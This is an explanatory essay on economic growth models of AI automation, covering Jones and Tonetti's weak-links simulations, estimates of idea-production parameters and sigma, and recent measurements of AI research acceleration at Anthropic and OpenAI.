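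To find out how quickly automation proceeded, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry and then estimate how far firms had automated each one in a given year. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

The results suggest that people have barely improved at any given task since 1950, while machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster. The finding about people is plausible, because a college graduate today who had to write an essay or invert a matrix without a computer would probably do little better than a graduate in 1950.

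Jones and Tonetti then calculate an innovation counterfactual in which machines kept improving after 1950 at the tasks they already did but never took over another one. TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that almost no spending went to them, and further improvements would have been worth as little as unlimited software is in the example above. For individual industries, where machines stop taking over new tasks only in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

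The 87% depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, which would mean productivity would have shrunk without further automation. The calculation also assumes that machines and people would still have improved at their historical rates, though the authors concede that researchers would presumably have worked on other things if nobody could automate new tasks.

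ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation matters even more. If the true pace was half as fast, the method can establish only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth. In January 2026, they called the estimate of the pace "the key 'weak link'" in their results. They have not yet repeated the queries often enough to give error bars, and in the printed instructions for the car industry they still ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

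### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. Output funds research, research produces better machines, and those machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run this model with two sets of numbers in the March 2026 version of the paper.

One simulation assumes that past trends continue, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

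In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. US income has grown more slowly than 4.2% a year since 2020, so 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines throughout the economy begin to improve as fast as computers have.

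Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will eventually do every task, and simulate three possibilities. In one, machines take over every task at a finite date, and growth explodes. In another, people keep about 3% of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the baseline case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

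If automation continues at its past pace, these three paths look the same for about 75 years. An economist in 2080 with perfect records could not tell from growth rates whether the economy was heading for infinite income or near-stagnation. But a policy's effect on the 22nd century would depend on which path the economy was on.

In the baseline case, the outcome depends on a single number, Φ (phi), which measures how strongly automation and research reinforce each other. It works much like the sum in the condition by Davidson and colleagues. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth in income per person settles at

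Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get Φ = 2.06 for the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 for the one that continues the past. With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes far longer than a century to get there. At Φ = 0.90 it would be 9%, and at 1.00 there would be no limit. Nobody can measure Φ to within 0.05, so the model says very little about the distant future even if its structure is right.

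### How the results changed between versions

The numbers changed considerably as Jones and Tonetti revised the paper. In slides from 9 January 2026, they used σ = 0.5 and had no separate computer-industry simulation. The table compares those slides with the March simulation that continues past trends.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | at least 6.2 points | at least 3.6 points |
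| TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| Extra income in 2060 compared with constant growth | 19% | 13% |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Long-run growth in the baseline case | Explodes | 19% a year |

The lower σ explains the changes in the accounting. When the March paper sets σ back to 0.5 as a check, the 6.2 points and the 134% reappear. It also explains much of the change in Φ. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ by adding people's improvement to the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), and then dividing by the economy's initial growth rate of 3%:

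- At σ = 0.3, (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) ÷ 3% ≈ 1.0.
- At σ = 0.5, (0.5% + 1.7%/0.5) ÷ 3% = 1.3.

A modest revision of one parameter changed the forecast from explosive growth to steady growth. The extra income forecast for 2060 changed much less, falling from 19% to 13%.

In the January version, a rough formula put infinite income 178 years away, and growth eventually reached at least 5% a year in every scenario. The March version puts infinite income at around 2060, but only because it adds the computer-industry case.

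According to Bayesian Investor's July blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later version of Jones and Tonetti's model uses σ = 0.2, and growth in its fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, compared with just under 10% in the March version. A lower σ should slow growth, so they must have changed something else too.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Weak links could also limit research, which matters more for the feedback loops. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. How much AI speeds up the lab's work depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The examples below use the equivalent of σ = 0.5, which Jones considers typical of research.

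About a third of R&D spending goes to things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the costs from the σ = 0.5 formula multiplies output by 1.5, and spending the money saved on more people for the remaining tasks multiplies it by 1.5 again. A single laboratory can easily hire these people, but if every laboratory tried to at once, researchers' wages would rise and the second gain would shrink.

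Even 2.25 overstates AI's effect, because much of the spending pays for microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and electricity. If AI could replace only half of these other inputs, infinite intelligence would raise the speed of research by just 44%.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that researchers do now. With infinitely productive AI, research goes 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks, 9 times as fast if it takes over half, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. As in the wider economy, most of the gain comes after AI has already taken over most of the tasks.

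Automating more tasks is not enough by itself, however. If machines now do half of all research tasks and took over the rest without becoming more productive on average than they are today, research would again go only 2.25 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI that took over 80% of people's tasks would also have to make machines about ten times as productive. If AI could take over only half of people's tasks, research would not quite become ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI was. Jones applies this to the forecast of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre made by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If most research tasks require hands and laboratories, millions of geniuses would not make research ten times as fast.

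AI should therefore speed up some fields more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously. To develop a new cancer drug, researchers have to find the right mutation, work out the shape and function of a protein, and design a compound that disrupts it. They then have to test the compound in cells, in animals and finally in people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, vastly sped up one of these steps but not the whole process. A trial that has to show whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however well it is designed.

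Faster research in some fields might still do little for the whole economy. Weak links limit progress within each field, and slow fields then limit overall productivity, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Some of the initial acceleration would also fade as ideas got harder to find.

Even without explosive growth, a modest acceleration could matter a great deal. If TFP growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year and stayed there, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. An economist who left out AI would underestimate those living standards by a factor of three.

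### The race between automation and weak links

Every calculation so far leaves people doing some share of tasks. If that share keeps falling, weak links can slow growth without preventing an explosion, and the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

Suppose machines have become so good at their tasks that only human work limits output. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do, and let displaced workers move to those tasks. Output is then proportional to

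h^(−1/(1−σ)),

so, with a constant workforce,

growth of output = rate at which h falls ÷ (1 − σ).

At σ = 0.3, if people lose 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2.4% a year and the share of tasks that people do halves every 41 years. For output to grow by 30% a year, that share would have to halve about every 3.8 years, compared with 5.3 years at σ = 0.5 and 3.3 years at σ = 0.2. The required pace of automation varies fairly little with σ, but it is roughly ten times the historical pace.

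Growth becomes hyperbolic if automation keeps accelerating. If each halving of the human share, h, takes half as long as the one before, h reaches zero at a finite date, which removes the limit on output. Bottlenecks therefore need not overturn the result of Davidson and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti agree that the feedback between automation and research eventually outweighs the bottlenecks, unless people must always do some essential tasks, but they expect this to take much longer.

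Coey gives a reason why it might not. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, and nobody can choose to work on the tasks that hold the economy back. In reality, whoever speeds up a slow task that limits a whole industry can become rich, so companies will aim their research at it.

This is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are too slow. Companies have had the same incentive since 1950, so the historical pace of automation already reflects it. Coey's argument would change the forecast only if AI made research on bottlenecks more effective than it used to be. That seems plausible for tasks that are slow because nobody has found a better method, but less so for a five-year clinical trial, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts survival.

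Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. An economy could then add workers to slow tasks far faster than its population grows. And in many jobs, AI may help a person do a slow task faster without replacing them, which the model doesn't allow. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused dementia patients, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, mainly because general-purpose robots will arrive around then. Bayesian Investor also predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Some weak links would remain, such as the supply of energy,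 but few would involve human labour. On this account, the two sides could accept the same economics and still predict different growth because they have different expectations about robots.

### Which facts would decide

It would be most useful to know how quickly the share of tasks that people do is falling now. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, so they miss most of the recent progress in AI. If careful measurement showed that this share was halving every few years, in physical work as well as on computers, weak links would do little to prevent explosive growth. The forecast for 2060 would look reasonable if the share was still halving only every few decades.

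AI's share of income could also help show whether slow tasks are limiting growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income falls when machines get better at tasks they already do and rises when they take over new ones. If AI becomes much cheaper and more capable but its share of income falls, as happened with computers after 2000, it is probably improving mostly at tasks that no longer limit output. A rapidly rising share would suggest that machines are taking over new tasks faster than the old ones become cheap.

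For research, Benjamin Jones proposes a more direct test. Researchers would choose a specific goal, such as a working drug, list every task it requires, and compare the cost of using people and AI for each one. They would then vary the amount of work put into particular tasks and measure how much sooner the whole project finished. An AI's average score on a set of questions can't replace this test, because strong answers can make up for weak ones in an average, but a single serious mistake can make a drug fail or a building collapse.

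## Why data from before strong AI may not fix the models' numbers

Measuring the pace of automation would narrow the forecasts, but the models also depend on β (how fast ideas get harder to find), λ (how much extra progress comes from adding researchers at the same time) and σ (how easily more of one task makes up for less of another). Economists estimate these numbers from records of human research. The estimates are uncertain even for the past, and strong AI could change the numbers.

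### How economists estimate β

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They get a rough number of researchers by dividing R&D spending by the wages of highly educated workers. They then divide a technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity, or growth per researcher. With λ set to 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves.

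In the US economy since 1930, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year while TFP has grown by about 1.5%, so β is a little over 3. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 in their 2017 working paper and later revised it to 3.1. For computer chips, research productivity fell by 7% a year while the technology improved by 35%, so β is 7/35 = 0.2.

Chips have the lower β even though chip research lost productivity faster than research in general. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but density doubled so many times in that period that each doubling made the next only slightly harder.

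The estimate of β therefore depends on what counts as a doubling. If a chip with 1,000 times as many transistors is only twice as useful, usefulness grows by about 3.5% a year, and the same research record gives a β of 7/3.5 = 2. Raw computing power may be the right measure for AI, since twice as much can run twice as many AI researchers, but it probably isn't the right measure of how valuable computers are to everyone else.

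Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, similarly argues that ideas are getting harder to find if one expects each researcher to deliver the same percentage growth every year, but that it isn't obvious why that should be the benchmark.

The estimates also vary widely between fields. In the working paper, β for corn is as high as 7.2. For cotton it is 2.5 or −0.9, depending on which research one counts, and the negative figure would mean that ideas were getting easier to find. Estimates from individual companies range from 0.9 to 1.8. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, so an economist with data only up to 1985 would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find.

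Even the claim that ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as an idea. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to measure ideas. They find that companies get more patents per unit of R&D than they used to, but that company growth has declined after accounting for growth in patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a change in the law can raise their number without any change in research. But if Fort and coauthors are right, AI that only produced more ideas might do little about the slowdown in growth.

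### What the American record can establish

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refits the equation to the US data for 1948 to 2014 that Bloom and colleagues used. The number of researchers and TFP both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. This makes it nearly impossible to separate the benefit of more researchers (λ) from the increasing difficulty of finding ideas (β). The 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating the two as three independent observations would.

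Their best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio λ/β is much more certain, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, as long as λ is above zero. With this ratio, 10% more researchers would eventually raise technology by 2.4%, compared with 3.1% in the worked example.

But the data don't clearly show that λ is above zero. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers has no effect on TFP (p = 0.13), in which case the 10% increase would achieve nothing. Few economists believe that hypothesis, mostly because of evidence from outside the TFP record, such as research on German Jewish émigrés and American invention.

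Other sources also leave λ, the response of new ideas to research effort, uncertain. A table of older studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, many of them based on patents.

The ratio λ/β is enough to predict growth in ordinary times, but not if research effort grows very fast. If the ratio is 0.3125, the historical 4% annual growth in researchers produces TFP growth of 1.25%. This holds whether λ is 1 and β is 3.2, or λ is 0.4 and β is 1.28. But in the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, research effort multiplies by five every year for the decade after AI matches human researchers. The first pair of values then gives as much progress in that decade as 310 ordinary years, and the second gives as much as 175.

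### Software estimates from chess and elsewhere

The feedback loop in software accelerates if λ/β for software is above 1, so this ratio matters more than most. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated frequently since 2013. The developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests per day to measure research effort. They measure progress by converting gains in the program's chess rating into the amount of computing power that would have produced the same gain.

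They estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a ratio of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimated ratio is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true ratio above 1.

Many researchers with little data use a simpler method and divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55%/23%, or about 2.4. The same data can therefore suggest that progress would fade or that it would take off, depending on the method. The simpler method works when effort and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The method can also mislead badly when λ is small.

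For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress over the whole period. They combined it with the number of people publishing in the field and with broad initial assumptions about the parameters. The SAT solvers in the table are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

| Field | Period | Median λ/β | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
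| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes a ratio below 1. That estimate has a weak basis, because it combines a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The equation itself also could not be checked, because there was only one observation per field.

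More data of this kind would leave other problems unsolved. The estimates depend on who counts as a researcher. For a chess program, that might be only the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who writes game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster in a young field, which lowers the estimated ratio. Researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments, and if some of the progress came from that, extra researchers contributed less than the estimates imply. People also tend to join fields that look promising, so progress may increase research effort as well as result from it.

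Bloom and colleagues had the same trouble measuring inputs. They wanted to study the falling price of light but couldn't work out how to count all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Output can be just as hard to measure. China's estimated TFP growth between 1978 and 2004 is 3.6% a year using one GDP series and close to zero using another.

Later work on AI software has not resolved the question. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, 1.07, also has an interval that extends well below and above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adjusts the evidence to account for shortages of computing power and for AI becoming smarter, and puts the probability that progress would accelerate at about 60%. In an essay listed on the page for Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill say they think the debate rests on shakier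 data than most people realise. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve the data.

### Estimates of σ

Economists can infer σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. If companies then use more than 10% more of it per researcher, σ is above 1, which means computers can readily replace people. If the increase is smaller, σ is below 1.

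Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this idea to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers replace each other easily, with σ above 1. Their other model accounts for researchers' need to test ideas on systems about as large as the current best ones. As those systems grow, a given number of chips supports fewer useful experiments. In that model σ is below 1, so a shortage of computing power would hold research back no matter how many AI researchers there were.

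Other economists use lower values, but Jones and Tonetti's 0.2 to 0.5 applies to all the tasks in an economy, and Tadepalli's 0.61 applies to tasks within AI research. Neither is an estimate of how well a vast number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips.

Past variation may be too small to reveal the difference. Suppose research depends equally on labour and computing power, and only labour increases:

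| Increase in research labour | Research output if σ = 0.5 | Research output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.09 times | 1.10 times |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 times | 266 times |

With noisy data, nobody could tell 1.09 from 1.10. The laboratories' data also mostly show what happens when researchers get more chips, because the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, far faster than any company could hire. In an intelligence explosion driven by software, the number of researchers would instead grow faster than the number of chips.

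### The Lucas critique

Even perfect estimates would describe research done by people. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a measured relation may stop holding when conditions change, because people change their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, inflation and unemployment used to move in opposite directions, which suggested that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and companies came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and unemployment didn't stay low. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists therefore look for "structural" relations, which the policy won't alter.

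Coey doubts that the idea production function is structural in this sense. AI could make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would lower β. It could also help them choose what to try next, which Coey expects to raise λ.

The values of β and λ measured for human researchers might not apply to machines. A person needs years of study to reach the edge of one field, and part of the measured β may reflect how much there now is to learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics discovered only five years ago. As for λ, Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers to a fall in researchers' average ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this fall in ability would not affect copies of an AI system.

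If AI raised λ from 0.75 to 1 and lowered β from 2.4 to 1.5, the long-run gain from 10% more research effort would rise from 3.0% to 6.6%. But λ could also fall, because copies of the same model may be more likely than a varied group of people to try the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Nobody can learn which effect is stronger from data in which all the researchers are human.

Skeptics reply that some economic relationships have held through every earlier general-purpose technology. Computers and the internet changed how scientists calculate, search and communicate, but research productivity kept falling. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) calls diminishing returns "arguably the bed-rock principle in economics". On this view, AI would speed up growth for a time, until diminishing returns slowed it again.

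This is a good reason to expect β to stay above zero, but whether software progress accelerates depends on how large β is. Strong AI would also add to the number of researchers, whereas computers and the internet only gave them better tools.

Historical evidence in the Foundation for American Innovation essay suggests that general-purpose technologies can change a growth equation. The essay relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In the US, that amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread on a large scale. British income per person shows similar breaks in the late 1600s and around 1830. The essay infers that AI would raise the yearly amount without producing sustained growth of 30%. But an estimate of the US amount made before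 1930 would have been wrong for the decades that followed, and nothing in the earlier data would have revealed the right number.

### Equations that agree on the past

Philippon's result is also a simple example of how two equations can give nearly the same values for decades and then diverge. After 20 years, TFP that grows by 1% a year is 1.22 times its initial level, and TFP that grows each year by 1% of its initial level is 1.20 times. After 200 years, the multiples are 7.3 and 3.

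Strong AI could make the equations' predictions diverge much sooner, because it might soon push research effort far outside its historical range. MacAskill and Moorhouse show this with two idea production functions. One is the usual power form, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. They find that if research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, nearly a ten-million-fold increase, technology improves about 50-fold, or by more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Calculating in yearly steps gives roughly this result. If effort grows smoothly within each year, the equation gives a 33-fold improvement, or about 280 years of progress.

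Their other equation is logarithmic:

growth of A = θ × ln(R).

In the logarithmic form, the units of research effort, R, are chosen so that a 1% increase from today's level raises growth by 0.75% of its current rate, as in the power form. The two equations therefore give almost the same growth rate after small changes in effort. But in the logarithmic form, each tenfold increase in effort adds 2.6 percentage points to growth, so seven such increases raise it from 1.5% to 19.6% a year.

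A logarithm is worth considering because some research can't be done in parallel. A growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that can be split up. Eventually almost all of those would be done, and extra researchers could only wait for experiments that have to be run one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that under this equation it is no longer clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade. Because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end, the decade would produce about 70 years' worth of progress.

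However, the logarithmic equation leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. It also doesn't fit the past, because with effort growing by 4% a year, it implies that growth was zero about 33 years ago.

One can repair it by using the power form up to today's level of effort and the logarithm above it, with β = 2.4 throughout. This hybrid fits every past observation exactly as well as the power form does, if effort has never been higher than it is now. The table shows how many years' worth of ordinary progress each equation predicts in one decade.

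| Idea production function | Effort grows 4% a year | Effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power form, ideas get harder to find | 10 | 280 |
| Logarithmic form, ideas don't get harder to find | 11.5 | 70 |
| Power form up to today's effort, then logarithmic; ideas get harder to find | 9.9 | 38 |

If research effort keeps growing at its historical rate, the first and last equations differ by about a month of progress after ten years, so even a perfect record of the past could not help anyone choose between them. If effort instead grows fivefold a year, they differ by more than two centuries of progress.

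The choice between the power and logarithmic forms also changes how much AI a given result would require. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that under the power form, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Under the logarithmic form, if ideas do not get harder to find, it would have to grow about 26 billion-fold.

Evidence about how research is done could help where growth data can't. If scientists knew what share of experiments in each field had to be done in sequence, they could judge how soon extra researchers would run out of useful work. But AI might change that share, for example by replacing some experiments with simulations.

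### Which stretch of history to use

Economists also have to decide how far back to look. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. According to the data Davidson uses, world output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

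David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's, fitted an equation to the longer record in 2020. In his model, the growth rate rises with a power of output, and random shocks push the economy above or below its expected path. Without further shocks, the fitted curve reaches infinity by 2047.

The curve fits current growth poorly. On a curve of this kind, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of years left before the singularity. The annual growth figures for 5000 BCE and 1400 are both roughly 200% divided by the number of years left until 2047. By that rule, world output should now be growing by about 10% a year, but it is growing by only about 3%.

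The usual explanation is that the feedback loop through population broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer people began to have fewer children. On this account, both records are correct but describe economies with different feedback loops, and strong AI would make the future economy resemble the older one.

The early data are also much worse than the modern data. Estimates of world output in 5000 BCE, for example, combine rough guesses about population with assumptions about how much people produced. It is hard to tell from such figures whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. A smooth acceleration would suggest that growth will rise again by default, while separate jumps would suggest that it will rise only if AI causes another jump.

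The choice of period also affects how one interprets β. The blog post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that each idea is harder to find than the last, but adds that people also get better at finding them. Its author regards the slowdown of roughly the last 50 years as an aberration, because over most of history people got better at finding ideas faster than ideas got harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy cover 1930 to 2015, so about half of their period falls within the slowdown and none of it falls within the long acceleration before the twentieth century.

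Davidson would give some weight to both records, relying more on the last 150 years for the near future and more on the last 10,000 for the distant future. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that estimates of a policy's effect would rest mainly on good data for the next decade and increasingly on guesses about the ancient world for the next century.

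## What has been measured so far in AI research and in the economy

Records of human research cannot show how research works once machines do most of it. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, whose researchers already delegate much of their work to AI.

### Progress at Anthropic

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the study, the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

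The evaluators concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main published measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives a ratio of 1.4.

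The evaluators guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and they are confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause it. They also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone fitting a growth model would want.

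In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators think it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reached a different conclusion from the same internal data. Publishing all the evidence might not have settled this disagreement, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

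It is also unclear whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. Including unreleased models makes that less plausible and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph in a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

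A one-time jump is a level effect, while a permanently steeper slope is a growth effect. Even a real doubling of the pace could fade. In the worked example of 10% more researchers, growth rose at first and then returned to its old rate as the easier ideas ran out. We can't tell from one year of scores whether the same will happen here.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.)

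Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each source contributes one unit of progress a year and computing power's contribution stays the same, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so Cotra raises the estimate of today's speed-up to perhaps tenfold.

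The result depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily extra work can make up for scarce computing power. The table shows the results for other values of σ, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace of AI progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
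| 1.5 times | 2 times | 3.3 times | 4 times | Infinite |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6.1 times | 9 times | Impossible |
| 3 times | 5 times | 12 times | 25 times | Impossible |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of help from AI could have doubled the overall pace. METR's central estimate is therefore some evidence against bottlenecks that tight, provided AI caused most of the acceleration, and not by making experiments cheaper. But the evaluators also said that a figure near 1.3 would not surprise them, and a fourfold speed-up of researchers would be enough to produce that even with tight bottlenecks.

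Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, close to Cotra's ten. But people are poor judges of this. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

AI has improved greatly since then, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models do speed up developers. But the trial has become unreliable because developers opt out. It needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and there are fewer of them as AI becomes more useful. This is a small version of the problem with innovation counterfactuals, because it is becoming harder to observe what would happen without AI, even for an afternoon of programming.

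### A sudden fall in prediction errors

OpenAI has published a different kind of record. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, to solve problems and follow instructions. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress on this kind of prediction is key to understanding progress in AI.

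Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws, the usual rules for how loss depends on computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

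The break may have a more mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. That would make the old slope unusually low and the new one unusually high. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

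OpenAI's data give this some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. The measurement may also be flawed, because OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and changed how its models split text into pieces. Toby Ord, who introduced the idea of generation times, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

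Loss does not measure everything a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

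The opposite may have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss had broken from its trend while two broad indexes of capability had not. They hypothesized that the gap might arise because models differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem.

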